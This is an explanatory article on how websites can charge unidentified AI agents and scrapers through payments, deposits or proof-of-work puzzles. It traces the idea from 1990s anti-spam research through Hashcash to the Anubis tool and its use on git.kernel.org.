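# Charging unidentified AI agents for access: payments, deposits and proof-of-work

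## What does it mean to charge an unidentified agent instead of excluding it?

Charging an unidentified AI agent for access means serving it only after it makes a payment, performs some computation, or puts down a deposit that it will lose if it misbehaves. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that does things on the web, such as reading pages, filling in forms or opening accounts, usually on behalf of a person or company. Websites have long sold access to known customers through accounts and subscriptions. Selling it request by request to software whose operator the site can't identify is a more recent idea.

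Suppose a small site publishes recipes and runs a forum for its readers. It receives a request for one page. Like every web request, this one comes with a network address (the IP address) and a line of text, the User-Agent string, in which the client describes itself. Neither is strong evidence of who sent the request, because anyone can write anything in the User-Agent string, and the address may belong to a cloud company that rents it out. The request has no signature. A few minutes later the same client, or one that looks like it, asks to open a forum account. Serving the page costs the owner a tiny fraction of a cent. Granting the account is riskier, because whoever holds it can post advertising, message other members or try to defraud them.

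### Four ways to answer

| The owner's choice | What the agent must supply | Usual HTTP reply | What remains for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | Nothing | 200, with the page | Carrying the expense and the risk |
| Block | Nothing | 403, "Forbidden" | Telling agents from human readers |
| Demand identity | A signature the site can check | 403, with a request for a signature | Deciding which signers to trust |
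| Demand a cost | Money, computation or a deposit | 402, "Payment Required", where the cost is money | Setting the price |

In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's access, and they prefer rate limits and standard identification headers to blanket blocking or a universal charge per query. This seems reasonable for the recipe page, which the person could have read for free. But the site would need a way to tell that the agent is acting for a person and to count that agent's requests, and the unsigned request doesn't let it do either.

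Blocking requires nothing of the agent, but someone must first distinguish it from other visitors. Site owners mostly do this by IP address. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that blocking an address also affects everyone else who uses it, both at the time and indefinitely afterwards, and leaves a wrongly blocked client with little recourse. Owners who cannot tell useful agents from harmful ones often refuse anything that looks automated, as Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*. Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web, blocks bots it has not verified unless the site owner chooses otherwise, Lee and Becker wrote in *Your site, your rules* in July 2026. They also announced that, from 15 September, new sites would by default keep AI agents and training crawlers off pages that carry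 advertising.

Charging relies on a distinction in Nottingham's draft between conditions such as payment, which do not necessarily require a bot to have a real-world identity, and lists of welcome or unwelcome bots, which imply that each bot has one.

### What a signature proves

The main proposal for giving bots an identity is Web Bot Auth, a standard being drafted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols. A bot's operator posts a public key at a web address. The bot signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then log, limit or block that web address as it would an IP address.

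Meunier and Major (2026) state in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the working group's draft of 1 September, that a valid signature proves only that the holder of a key published at that address signed the message. It "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether the agent is benign. The protocol does not try to stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, and signing is optional. The design serves honest bots that want sites to recognise them on the next visit.

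*Attestation* is cryptographic evidence, checkable by a website, of who operates an agent or what software it runs. A Web Bot Auth signature counts as attestation if the site can recognise the owner of the domain that hosts the key. A signature from an unfamiliar, newly registered domain only lets the site link one visit to the next. An *unattested agent*, honest or not, presents no such evidence. A *rogue agent* acts outside the authority of any responsible person, through misuse, malfunction or aims of its own.

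Being unattested is different from being rogue. A student's home-made research assistant is unattested but harmless. A company's signed shopping agent is rogue if it malfunctions and starts opening accounts nobody asked for, even though its signatures remain valid.

Unsigned requests will remain common for some time. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which compiles Cloudflare's public data, reports that 0.1 per cent of 114,605 leading domains scanned supported Web Bot Auth. That figure counts domains, not agents, but it suggests that few sites are set up for signatures. The charter for the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group also leaves out techniques for distinguishing non-participating bots from ordinary browsers. An unsigned visitor may therefore be a person, so any payment, deposit or proof-of-work required of unsigned visitors can fall on people too.

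### Why sites began to charge

The web has had a status code for payment, HTTP 402 "Payment Required", since the early 1990s. It went almost unused because, according to Marro and colleagues, sites came to rely on advertising and subscriptions for funding. Under that arrangement, site owners let search engines copy their pages in return for readers.

AI crawlers, which collect pages for training models and answering questions, bring sites far fewer visits. Cloudflare publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visit the company sends to a site. SEOmator puts the ratios for October 2026 at 4,049 for Perplexity, 782 for OpenAI, 484 for Anthropic and 3.8 for Google. The ratios change a good deal over time. In January, Anthropic's was 47,778 and Perplexity's was 111. OpenAI's ratio rose in October mostly because links from ChatGPT stopped carrying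 the header Cloudflare uses to count referrals.

*Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, July 2026) reports that 52 per cent of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify by purpose were for AI training, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it has an interest in these figures. AI is also the smaller part of automated traffic. In SEOmator's October breakdown, AI bots made 6.3 per cent of requests and crawlers with mixed purposes made 4.0 per cent, while other bots made 54.6 per cent.

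Bot traffic on a single site can be far above the average. In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the owner of a donor database with 1.5 million pages reports counting 214 bot page loads for each human one. Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day there and had never sent the site a visitor.

Two payment schemes appeared in 2025. Cloudflare's pay per crawl lets a site charge registered AI crawlers a flat price per request, and x402 is an open protocol for paying within the request. The crawl-to-refer figures support charging crawlers that belong to known companies. They are much less informative about unidentified agents, since Cloudflare can compute a ratio only for a crawler it can tie to an operator.

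### Why a limit per visitor fails

A quota, such as ten pages a week for each visitor, would be gentler than a price, but one visitor can easily evade it on the web by posing as many. LWN, a Linux news site, found scrapers (programs that copy sites in bulk) coming from "literally millions of IP addresses", none of which made more than two or three requests in a week. *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026), from the security company CrowdSec, traces one scraping operation to 51,000 home connections. Such networks often use the connections of households that accepted an app's terms without reading them. These households browse from the same addresses, so blocking them shuts out real readers.

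In a *Sybil attack*, one actor poses as many to escape a limit set per visitor. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on networks in which computers must deal with strangers. Suppose a system admits newcomers only after they pass a test of resources, such as a computational puzzle. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present at least ρ identities. If the system does not test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can present as many as it likes, because it can pass one test, free its machine and take the next. Since visitors to a website arrive at different times, a one-off test cannot show that two of them are different people, however hard the test is.

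Charging for each request avoids this problem because the site doesn't need to know which identities belong to the same visitor. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020) observe in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* that attackers on open networks are not "ID-bounded", since new identities cost nothing, but are often "resource-bounded", since they have only so many machines or so much bandwidth. If a site allows *L* requests per identity and a new identity costs *i*, an attacker who wants *N* requests needs *N*/*L* identities and pays *iN*/*L*, which is close to zero when *i* is. If the site instead charges *c* per request, the attacker pays *cN* regardless of how many identities they use. For example, a million addresses making two requests each can take two million pages while staying under a ten-page quota. At a tenth of a cent per page, those pages cost $2,000, the same as if one address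 had requested them all.

Charging can be combined with vetting. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose that an outside body vet each bot once and give it an anonymous credential. The site learns that a visitor has been vetted, but not which bot it is, and can cap the use of each credential. The vetting could be just a $100 payment. Rescorla and Barnes warn that where registration is cheap, a bot can obtain several credentials. In the terms above, *i* is $100, so the quota again limits use to some extent. But the same vetting is good for any number of sites and many periods, so the fee per request at any one site may be very small.

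### Four jobs for a cost

Site owners who want to charge agents can have different aims. They may want to slow requests down, compensate the site, separate serious visitors from careless ones, or deter harm. A scheme can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

The simplest thing a charge can do is slow the agent down. Suppose a site demands proof-of-work for each request, in the form of a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check. If each puzzle occupies a processor for two seconds, a machine that solves them one at a time can make at most 43,200 requests a day. This reduces the site's traffic but earns the owner nothing, because the visitor spends the money on electricity and hardware.

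Repayment, by contrast, can give a site's owner an income without reducing the load on the server. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a file in which a site posts its terms for machines, and the sample file charges training crawlers 0.2 cents per request. At that price, the Amazon crawler on PatronView would owe $234 a day, but the server would be just as busy if Amazon paid.

Sorting works through costly signalling, which Gupta and colleagues illustrate with a game about college. Attending takes a smart student 1 unit of effort and a weak student 3, and a job is worth 2 to either. An employer gains 2 by hiring a smart student and loses 2 by hiring a weak one. College teaches nothing in this game, but smart students attend because they gain 1 overall, and weak students stay away because they would lose 1, so the employer can safely hire graduates. Without college, if a share *p* of applicants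 are smart, the employer expects 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from each hire. This is a loss when *p* is below one half, so the employer then hires nobody. An owner who blocks every suspected bot is in much the same position, and a charge that sorted visitors would let some of them back in.

The game depends on the two kinds of student facing different costs. A flat fee in dollars is the same for everyone, so it sorts visitors only by how much they value getting in. A $1 charge for a forum account will discourage people and agents who would have signed up and never returned, but a fraudster who expects to make $50 from the account will pay it and look like a serious member.

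A fee can deter fraudsters without repaying the site. If the fee is $100, the fraudster leaves, but so does nearly everyone else, so the site collects almost nothing.

### When a price deters

The condition behind these examples is short. Let *c* be the price of a request and *v* the value that the actor gets from it. The price stops the actor only if

*c* > *v*.

For an attack that takes many requests, *v* is the total gain divided by the number of requests. Copying all 1.5 million pages of a site like PatronView at 0.2 cents each costs $3,000. A hobbyist who values the copy at $500 would gain about 0.03 cents per page and gives up, while a competitor who values it at $10,000 would gain about 0.67 cents per page and pays. Abuse that depends on volume tends to have a low *v*, so it is easier to deter by charging than fraud through a single account, which can have a high *v*.

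The condition does not include the harm to the site. A request that would ruin the owner may be worth almost nothing to the sender, and then a small price is enough to deter it. If the request is worth a lot to the sender, a price that only covers the damage may not be enough. The price also has to stay below *u*, the value of access to an honest visitor, or the site loses the people it was trying to keep. It must therefore fall between *v* and *u*, which is possible only if *v* is less than *u*. The recipe site's forum probably has no such price, because few newcomers would pay $50 to discuss bread.

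The inequality also depends on the actor comparing the two sides and spending its own money. A malfunctioning agent may not compare them at all. And *c* is the cost to the actor, so it can be close to zero for an agent spending stolen money, whatever price the site sets.

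## How does a proof-of-work puzzle charge a visitor, and why did it fail against spam?

A proof-of-work puzzle makes a visitor spend computing time instead of money. Cryptographers first proposed this for email, where recipients have much the same problem as the owner of the recipe site. A stranger sends them something, perhaps with a false return address, and could send a million more copies for almost nothing. Researchers also did their most careful work on email, calculating how much computing time a puzzle would have to take and whether honest senders could spare it.

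### Paying with computation

Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) begins with one of them coming home from a short holiday to 241 messages. They wanted to charge for sending mail, but ruled out ordinary postage because a note to a friend would then cost about as much as a stamp. Instead, the sender's computer would evaluate a *pricing function*, which might take ten seconds to compute, while checking the answer takes a hundredth of a second. Computing a thousand answers should also take about a thousand times as long as computing one, so that bulk senders save no time per message.

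The sender's mail program starts with the message *m*, the time *t* and the destination *d*. It runs them through a hash function *h*, which turns any input into a short string of bits that looks random and changes completely if the input changes at all. The program then computes

*y* = *f*(*h*(*m*, *t*, *d*))

and sends *y* along with the message and the time. The recipient's program checks that *y* is the right answer for that message, time and address. It discards the message if the answer is wrong or if the time is far from the present. An answer computed for one recipient is useless for any other, so a spammer with a million addresses has a million puzzles to solve.

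The simplest *f* in the paper is a square root. Given a number *x* and a prime *p* about 1,024 bits long, the sender must find a *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. This takes roughly a thousand multiplications, and checking the answer takes one. With another candidate, the sender must guess *k* bits correctly, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the work.

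### Hashcash

The best-known puzzle, Hashcash, relies on the same kind of guessing. Back released it in 1997 without knowing of Dwork and Naor's work, and described it in *Hashcash* (2002). To make a Hashcash "stamp", the sender's program writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the date, some random characters and a counter, then hashes the line. If the first *k* bits of the hash are all zero, the line is a valid stamp. Otherwise the program adds one to the counter and tries again. Nobody knows a substantially faster method.

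The recipient's program hashes the line once, counts the zeros, and checks that the stamp has the recipient's address and a recent date and isn't in a database of stamps already used. The manual for Ubuntu's *hashcash* tool gives a default of 20 zero bits and a lifetime of 28 days, with two days' leeway for computers whose clocks are wrong. The recipient can delete expired stamps from the database, which would otherwise grow forever.

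Each bit of a hash is zero with probability one half, so a single attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ and the average number of attempts is

2ᵏ.

For *k* = 20 this is 1,048,576. If the sender's machine computes a million hashes per second, a stamp takes 1.05 seconds on average to make and a millionth of a second to check. The average time to make one rises to 2.1 seconds at *k* = 21 and about 18 minutes at *k* = 30. Because the search is a matter of luck, about one stamp in twenty takes more than three times the average.

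An email's sender usually can't ask the recipient for a puzzle first, so Hashcash lets senders set their own. Back points out that an attacker could spend a year making stamps that all carry the same future date and then use them in a single day. For a web request, both machines are online together, so the server can prevent this by choosing a fresh random challenge that the visitor must include in the line. It can also raise *k* when it is busy and drop the puzzle when it is idle. If visitors are all competing for access, they get connections roughly in proportion to their processing power.

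### Narrowing the gap between fast and slow machines

Puzzles that depend on processor speed favour whoever has the fastest machine. In *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (2005) compare a 2.5 GHz PC with a 33 MHz Palm handheld. They estimate that a puzzle taking a few seconds on a new PC might take a minute on an old one and several minutes on a handheld. A puzzle hard enough to slow down a spammer with new machines could therefore make email unusable for someone with an old one.

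Their remedy is a *memory-bound* puzzle, in which the machine spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. The time needed to read from main memory typically differed by no more than a factor of two among computers built in the previous five years, and almost always by less than a factor of four.

The puzzle uses a function *F* that is quick to run forwards and slow to run backwards. The recipient picks a secret number *x*₀ and applies *F* repeatedly, mixing in the step number each time:

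*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ᵢ) xor *i*,

where xor combines two numbers bit by bit. After *s* steps the recipient sends the sender the last number and a checksum of the path, and the sender has to find *x*₀. The best way to do this appears to be to build a large table showing, for every number, which inputs *F* turns into it, and then to work backwards by looking numbers up. The table must be larger than the processor's cache, the small fast memory on the chip, so that nearly every look-up means a wait for main memory. Several inputs can give the same result, so the way back keeps branching. On average the sender makes about *s*²/4 look-ups, whereas the recipient applied *F* only *s* times. With 1,000 steps, that is 250,000 look-ups.

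Abadi and colleagues had not proved that every program solving their puzzle would have to rely on memory. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, showed that a program could eventually avoid doing so, because a fast enough processor can recompute the inverse of *F* more quickly than it can look it up. They designed a different puzzle, a long walk through a fixed table of random numbers in which each number helps determine where to look next. They proved a minimum number of memory reads for an idealised version. The practical version ran only about four times slower on a 233 MHz set-top box than on a 3.06 GHz workstation. Their analysis excluded spammers who build special hardware, such as a chip with an enormous cache.

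Dwork and colleagues also estimated how a ten-second puzzle would affect spam. Each machine could send about 8,000 messages a day, so spammers would need 250,000 to 375,000 machines to keep sending the two to three billion spams then sent daily. By 2004, spammers had begun taking over other people's computers instead of buying their own, and some estimates held that a single virus could infect a million or more.

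### What price would have stopped spam?

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spam if every email carried one, and whether honest senders could still send their mail. They exempted only mailing lists, whose subscribers would accept the list's messages without a separate puzzle for each.

The first step was to estimate how much legitimate email each computer sent. Industry estimates for mid-2004 put total email at about 72 billion messages a day, 65 per cent of it spam. That left 25 billion legitimate messages, or about 100 for each of the internet's roughly 260 million computers. Mailing lists accounted for about 40 per cent of legitimate mail at a large British internet provider, and excluding that share reduced the average to 60 emails per computer per day.

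Their calculation assumes that the spammer buys the machines. A $500 PC that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, electricity adds 25 cents, and a share of an internet connection adds less than 25 cents, for a total of about $1. A spammer who runs 100 machines and wants a profit of $100 a day therefore needs each machine to bring in $2. If advertisers pay 0.1 cents per email, each machine has to send 2,000 emails a day. A puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds per email limits a machine to that number, since a day has 86,400 seconds.

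The result depends heavily on the price of 0.1 cents per email, which was a judgement about what spammers could charge once puzzles made spam scarce. At the going rate of about 0.005 cents, a 2.2-second puzzle would have been enough. But spammers had charged as much as 0.1 cents in the past, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford it again. Roughly 0.003 per cent of spam messages led to a sale, so at 0.1 cents per email an advertiser would pay $33 per sale. A mortgage lead was worth $50, which gives an email advertising mortgages a *v* of about 0.15 cents. Even the 43.2-second puzzle would not stop that email, because *c* would still be less than *v*.

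*Headroom* is the ratio between the activity a charge still allows and what an average honest user needs. Before accounting for differences in machine speed, it is 2,000/60, or about 33. However, a spammer will buy machines that solve puzzles quickly, while other people use the ones they have. Laurie and Clayton therefore divided by four, the smallest speed ratio between fast and slow machines that memory-bound puzzles had achieved, and got a headroom of about 8. An ordinary hash puzzle would have left much less, since they estimated that ten seconds' work on a 3 GHz Pentium could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot.

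Laurie and Clayton's other calculation, which they considered more realistic, assumes that spammers solve the puzzles on hijacked machines. The MyDoom virus had infected one in 85 customers at the British provider, which would mean three million machines worldwide at the same rate. A virus that solved puzzles in the background would be harder to notice than one that sent mail. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and aimed to reduce spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day. To limit each machine to 250 messages a day, a puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. Headroom is 250/60, or about 4. They didn't divide by four again, because hijacked machines would be a mixture of fast and slow.

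If the target were one spam per thousand legitimate emails, the limit would be 25 emails a day, less than half of what the average non-spamming machine sends.

| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Puzzle time per email | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Headroom | about 8 | about 4 |
| Honest senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
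| Honest senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The last two rows come from the provider's records of about 50,000 customers on one weekday. Laurie and Clayton removed the customers whom spammers or viruses were exploiting and those whose mail was looping because of a configuration fault. Of the rest, 93.5 per cent sent fewer than 60 emails that day, but a small number sent far more. Some of the heaviest senders may have been running mailing lists, which would be exempt, but others would have been businesses writing to their customers.

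The hourly figures are higher because a spammer's machine runs day and night, while many people switch on a computer, send their mail and switch it off. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the two daily limits come to 83 and 11 emails an hour. The paper prints the percentages in the opposite order, but the stricter limit must affect more people. The 5 per cent is probably too low, since the limit of 83 does not account for slow machines. But going over an hourly limit only delays the mail. Someone who writes 20 emails in an hour would wait almost two hours for the last 346-second puzzle to finish.

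Data from one provider on one day is weak evidence for exact percentages, but the argument about headroom is stronger. The amount honest users send varies by factors of ten or a hundred, so a limit set at four or eight times the average will always catch some of them. Laurie and Clayton thought a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton (2018) wrote that "the bad guys have more computers than the good guys" and that raising the price would stop only spam with low profit margins.

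Email never provided a proper test of this, because hardly anyone used the puzzles. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, could give a message credit for a Hashcash stamp. In *Remove HashCash support from trunk*, Krohns (2019) proposed deleting the feature and wrote that he didn't think anyone had used it even 15 years earlier. Proof-of-work therefore failed against spam both because the arithmetic was discouraging and because senders had little reason to make stamps that few recipients looked for.

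### Charging strangers more than friends

The 2004 calculation applies to a puzzle that is equally hard for everyone. Giving spammers harder puzzles than honest senders would leave more room to deter spam without blocking legitimate email. In *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) proposed setting the difficulty according to each sender's past behaviour. A new sender has to solve a puzzle that takes about 350 seconds for each email. After 14 emails with no detected spam, the time drops to 10 seconds. A single detected spam brings back the harder puzzle for the next 14 emails.

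They simulated this with a filter that catches 99 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest mail. Spammers had to compute for an average of 349 seconds per email, and honest senders for 52. By Laurie and Clayton's measure, an honest machine could send about 1,660 emails a day at that average, 28 times what it needs, while a spammer's machine could send only about 250.

Most of the honest sender's 52 seconds comes from the filter's mistakes. The chance that at least one of 14 honest emails has been wrongly flagged is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13 per cent, and the sender's computer must then work for 350 seconds per email instead of 10. In runs with no false alarms and a 10-email penalty, the average for honest senders was almost exactly 10 seconds. Every newcomer, and anyone the filter had just misjudged, would fare much worse than the 52-second average, needing 82 minutes of computing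 to send 14 emails at 350 seconds each.

This scheme works only if the recipient can recognise a sender from one message to the next. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, accepts that giving every sender the same puzzle would fail, and describes varying the difficulty by reputation as price discrimination. An ordinary puzzle is like cash, which is worth the same whoever hands it over, while a puzzle based on reputation is more like a credit card, because someone has to keep an account. Liu also worried about who would keep that account. In Penny Black, a Microsoft research project, a central server issued a ticket for each email and later confirmed that it was valid, which could have shown Microsoft who was writing to whom.

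Reputation pricing only has to recognise a sender, not know who it is, so even a Web Bot Auth signature from an unfamiliar domain would be enough. An agent that switched domains to escape a bad record would have to solve the newcomer's puzzle again. This would raise *i*, the cost of a new identity in the earlier notation for Sybil attacks, from nearly nothing to 82 minutes of computing. Agents that sign nothing are harder to handle. The scrapers that LWN saw made two or three requests from each address, so they would always get the newcomer's puzzle, but so would an honest reader whose address keeps changing.

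Dwork and Naor's 1992 design already let each recipient keep a list of frequent correspondents who could send mail without solving a puzzle. It also had a central authority with a secret shortcut for solving puzzles, which approved bulk mailers could use for a fee. Dwork and colleagues' 2003 summary of the idea began "If I don't know you". Liu and Camp found that the scheme would work even if known senders did no computation, provided that strangers had to do more than about 400 seconds of it. A stranger would then have to do that work or find someone to introduce them. According to Clayton, no one ever implemented a system that challenged strangers and let friends through, because it is less simple than an email that carries its own proof.

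*Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2007) describes a way to vary the work required of senders without keeping records about them. The receiving server runs each message through a spam filter and requires a puzzle only if the filter flags the message as suspicious. With a filter that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the puzzle could take an hour. Honest senders would have to solve one for every thousand messages, an average of 3.6 seconds per message, while a machine sending spam could deliver only about 24 messages a day.

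This calculation assumes that the spammer solves the puzzles. A spammer could instead abandon every message that draws a challenge and rely on the one in a thousand that the filter misses, doing no worse than against the filter alone. Gardner-Stephen suggests temporarily blocking senders who repeatedly abandon challenges, but the server has to recognise those senders, and a spammer with many hijacked machines can spread the attempts among them. Here, the puzzle mainly helps people whom the filter misjudges. A server can't reasonably reject every message that has a 5 per cent chance of being spam, but it can ask the sender to do some extra work, which lets an honest sender get through where an ordinary block would not.

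Targeted puzzles therefore don't require identity, but they do require content that a filter can judge. Emails and posts on the recipe site's forum both contain text, so the method could carry over to the forum fairly directly, but a bare request for a page gives a filter almost nothing to read.

### Which of the 2004 assumptions hold for the web?

Laurie and Clayton note that proof-of-work has also been proposed for metering website visits, and recommend their analysis to anyone considering such uses. Several of their assumptions about email also apply to websites. Machines still differ in speed, and an abuser can choose fast ones. Some attackers control computers they don't own, although a scraper that routes traffic through a household's internet connection may not be able to use the household's processor. Legitimate use probably varies as much as it does for email, since one reader may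 open three recipes while another has an agent compare three hundred.

Proof-of-work is much easier to introduce on the web than in email. Hashcash needed senders everywhere to install software, and a recipient who required its stamps would have lost most of their mail. A website can send the puzzle along with the program that solves it, and an ordinary browser will run the program, so the owner doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the scheme. The server can also issue fresh challenges, which prevents visitors from stockpiling solutions.

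An email can wait 43 seconds in the background without the sender noticing, but a person who clicks on a link will not wait that long for a web page, so a puzzle on a website can charge very little. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 per machine per day, a second of computing costs about 0.0012 cents. Copying PatronView's 1.5 million pages with a two-second puzzle on each would take 35 machine-days and cost about $35, compared with $3,000 at 0.2 cents a page. To charge 0.2 cents in computing time, the site would have to make each visitor wait almost three minutes per page.

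Headroom on the web can therefore be large and still not help the site owner much. Someone who opens 100 pages a day through two-second puzzles spends 200 seconds on them, which gives a headroom of 432. But the same puzzles let a single scraping machine open 43,200 pages a day. With email, puzzles hard enough to deter spammers left too little room for honest senders. On the web, the puzzles that readers will put up with also leave scrapers plenty of room.

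Waiting matters less for things a person does only once. Abadi and colleagues expected that Microsoft might use their puzzles to control account creation, and someone joining a forum might accept a five-minute delay. But if computing costs $1 a day, five minutes costs about a third of a cent. This could discourage a spammer who needs a hundred thousand accounts and expects to earn very little from each, but not a fraudster who expects to make $50 from one.

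The average of 60 emails per machine has no obvious equivalent for AI agents. That average was for computers that each served about two people, whereas a company may run agents for thousands of customers on a few servers. If 10,000 customers each had an agent read 20 pages a day, two-second puzzles would keep nearly five machines busy around the clock. A company could afford that, but an honest operator would look much like a bulk scraper. To treat the two differently, a site would again need some way to recognise them.

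Website owners may also have a different goal. Laurie and Clayton wanted a puzzle hard enough to eliminate nearly all spam, because even a small share of 47 billion messages a day is a nuisance. The owner of an overloaded website may be satisfied if scrapers slow down or move on to an easier target. Site owners now use Anubis, a program that puts a hash puzzle in front of a website, largely for that purpose.

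## Does proof-of-work keep AI scrapers out today?

Proof-of-work keeps out some AI scrapers, but many can now solve the puzzles, and the computing costs them very little. Most of the evidence comes from Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after an Amazon crawler overloaded Iaso's code server. The Linux kernel, GNOME, FFmpeg and Wine projects use it, according to Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026).

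### What Anubis requires of a visitor

Anubis sits between the internet and a site's web server, and checks each request against rules that the site owner can edit. A rule can let the request through, refuse it, demand a challenge, or change its *weight*, a score for how suspicious it looks. The release notes in Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers* (Techaro is the organisation behind Anubis) gave these sample settings in June 2025:

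| Weight | What the visitor must do | Average number of hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| 0 to 9 | Load a page that reloads itself, with no script | 0 |
| 10 to 19 | Solve a puzzle of difficulty 2 | 256 |
| 20 or more | Solve a puzzle of difficulty 4 | 65,536 |

The puzzle works like Hashcash, except that Anubis supplies both the string to hash and a short JavaScript program that does the work, using a hash function called SHA-256. Difficulty *d* means that the hash must begin with *d* zeros in hexadecimal, where each digit has 16 possible values, so the average number of attempts is

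16ᵈ.

Each step up in difficulty multiplies the work by 16. Difficulty 4 takes 2¹⁶ hashes on average, and difficulty 5 takes 2²⁰, or about a million. A visitor who solves the puzzle receives a signed cookie that grants access.

A visitor whose User-Agent string contains "Mozilla" or "Opera", as nearly every browser's does, starts with 10 points. Under the sample settings, an ordinary browser then has to compute 256 hashes. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, assumes that a browser computes half a million hashes per second, so this would take about half a millisecond. Many site owners set the difficulty higher. The default in Anubis's code was 4 when the security researcher Tavis Ormandy checked in August 2025, the Linux kernel's sites have used 4 and 5, and FFmpeg's mailing-list site has used 6.

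In *Anubis*, Ormandy reports from the code that the pass lasts seven days by default. Owners can change this. In a Hacker News discussion that semiquaver started in August 2026, crote points out that a pass works only from the IP address used to earn it. A scraper that changes address has to solve another puzzle.

Software that doesn't imitate a browser may not have to solve the puzzle. Sourceware, which hosts free-software projects, announced in *scraperbot protection* (2025) that scripts, search engines and anyone who removed "Mozilla" and "Opera" from their browser's User-Agent string would get through without it. A scraper could also remove those words, but it would then stand out from ordinary readers and the site's owner could block it. If an AI agent openly identifies itself as one, the owner's rules may let it in without a puzzle or refuse it. Anubis comes with lists for refusing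 AI crawlers by name, so it combines proof-of-work with a weak form of identification.

Techaro's project description, *Anubis*, calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" because it will block smaller scrapers and may hinder the Internet Archive. Techaro has been making exceptions. Its August 2026 release notes, *v1.27.0-pre2*, describe a version that lets the Portuguese web archive in by default and adds a rule refusing one AI company's crawler.

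The main change in 2026 is to the puzzle. In September, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version would let owners replace SHA-256 with argon2id, which needs a lot of memory as well as processor time. This is the same idea as the memory-bound puzzles for email, and Iaso expects it to defeat solvers that run on graphics chips. Iaso's sample setting is difficulty 6. Iaso explained on Hacker News that the new difficulty counts bits instead of hexadecimal digits, so this setting would mean 64 (2⁶) evaluations of a much slower function. Owners could also adjust the work by factors of 2 instead of 16. *I hate compilers* (Iaso, 2026) describes translating the solver into slower JavaScript for browsers that have switched off WebAssembly, the fast code format these puzzles use.

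### What happened on sites that installed it

The fullest account comes from git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's source code and its history. Anyone can download the entire history with one command. Scrapers instead request it as web pages, one change at a time, and the server has to build each page on request. The main repository holds 1.48 million recorded changes, and the site has 922 copies of it, so the site has several billion valid addresses.

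*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports that the site's administrators first tried blocking scrapers, initially by User-Agent string, then by IP address, then by whole network. The scrapers then imitated browsers and moved to millions of home and mobile connections. Each address made four or five requests and never returned, so blocking it was pointless by the time the administrators had identified it.

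The administrators then installed Anubis at difficulty 4, and the bots stopped coming almost immediately. After a few months they returned and solved the puzzles. Raising the difficulty to 5 kept them out for a few more months, but phones took several seconds to solve the puzzle and became uncomfortably warm. By August 2026 the bots were solving difficulty 5 too. The administrator, posting on social media as Ryabitsev-Prime, wrote that difficulty 6 would leave the site usable only for "extremely patient people".

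Anubis handled about 6 million requests a day in late August. It stopped 66 per cent of them, while 33 per cent came with a solved puzzle. Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2 per cent of all requests, or 120,000 a day, are legitimate. On that estimate, scrapers account for at least 94 per cent of the roughly 2 million requests that get through each day.

Anubis still seems to be saving the site a good deal of computing. Building pages for scrapers keeps about 14 of the site's 90 processor cores busy. If the 4 million requests that Anubis stops each day took as much computing to serve as the scraper requests that get through, they would occupy another 30 cores. That is probably an overestimate, because some of them may be repeated attempts by bots that would have stopped after one successful request.

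These figures are approximate. In another post that month, Ryabitsev-Prime put bot traffic at 7 million requests a day and wrote that Anubis, together with some analysis of the requests, was filtering out about 45 per cent of all traffic. Ryabitsev cautions that the bots look and act like real browsers, so any count is partly a guess. The administrators are now switching off some of the site's features to reduce how many pages a scraper can request, which will make the effect of Anubis harder to isolate.

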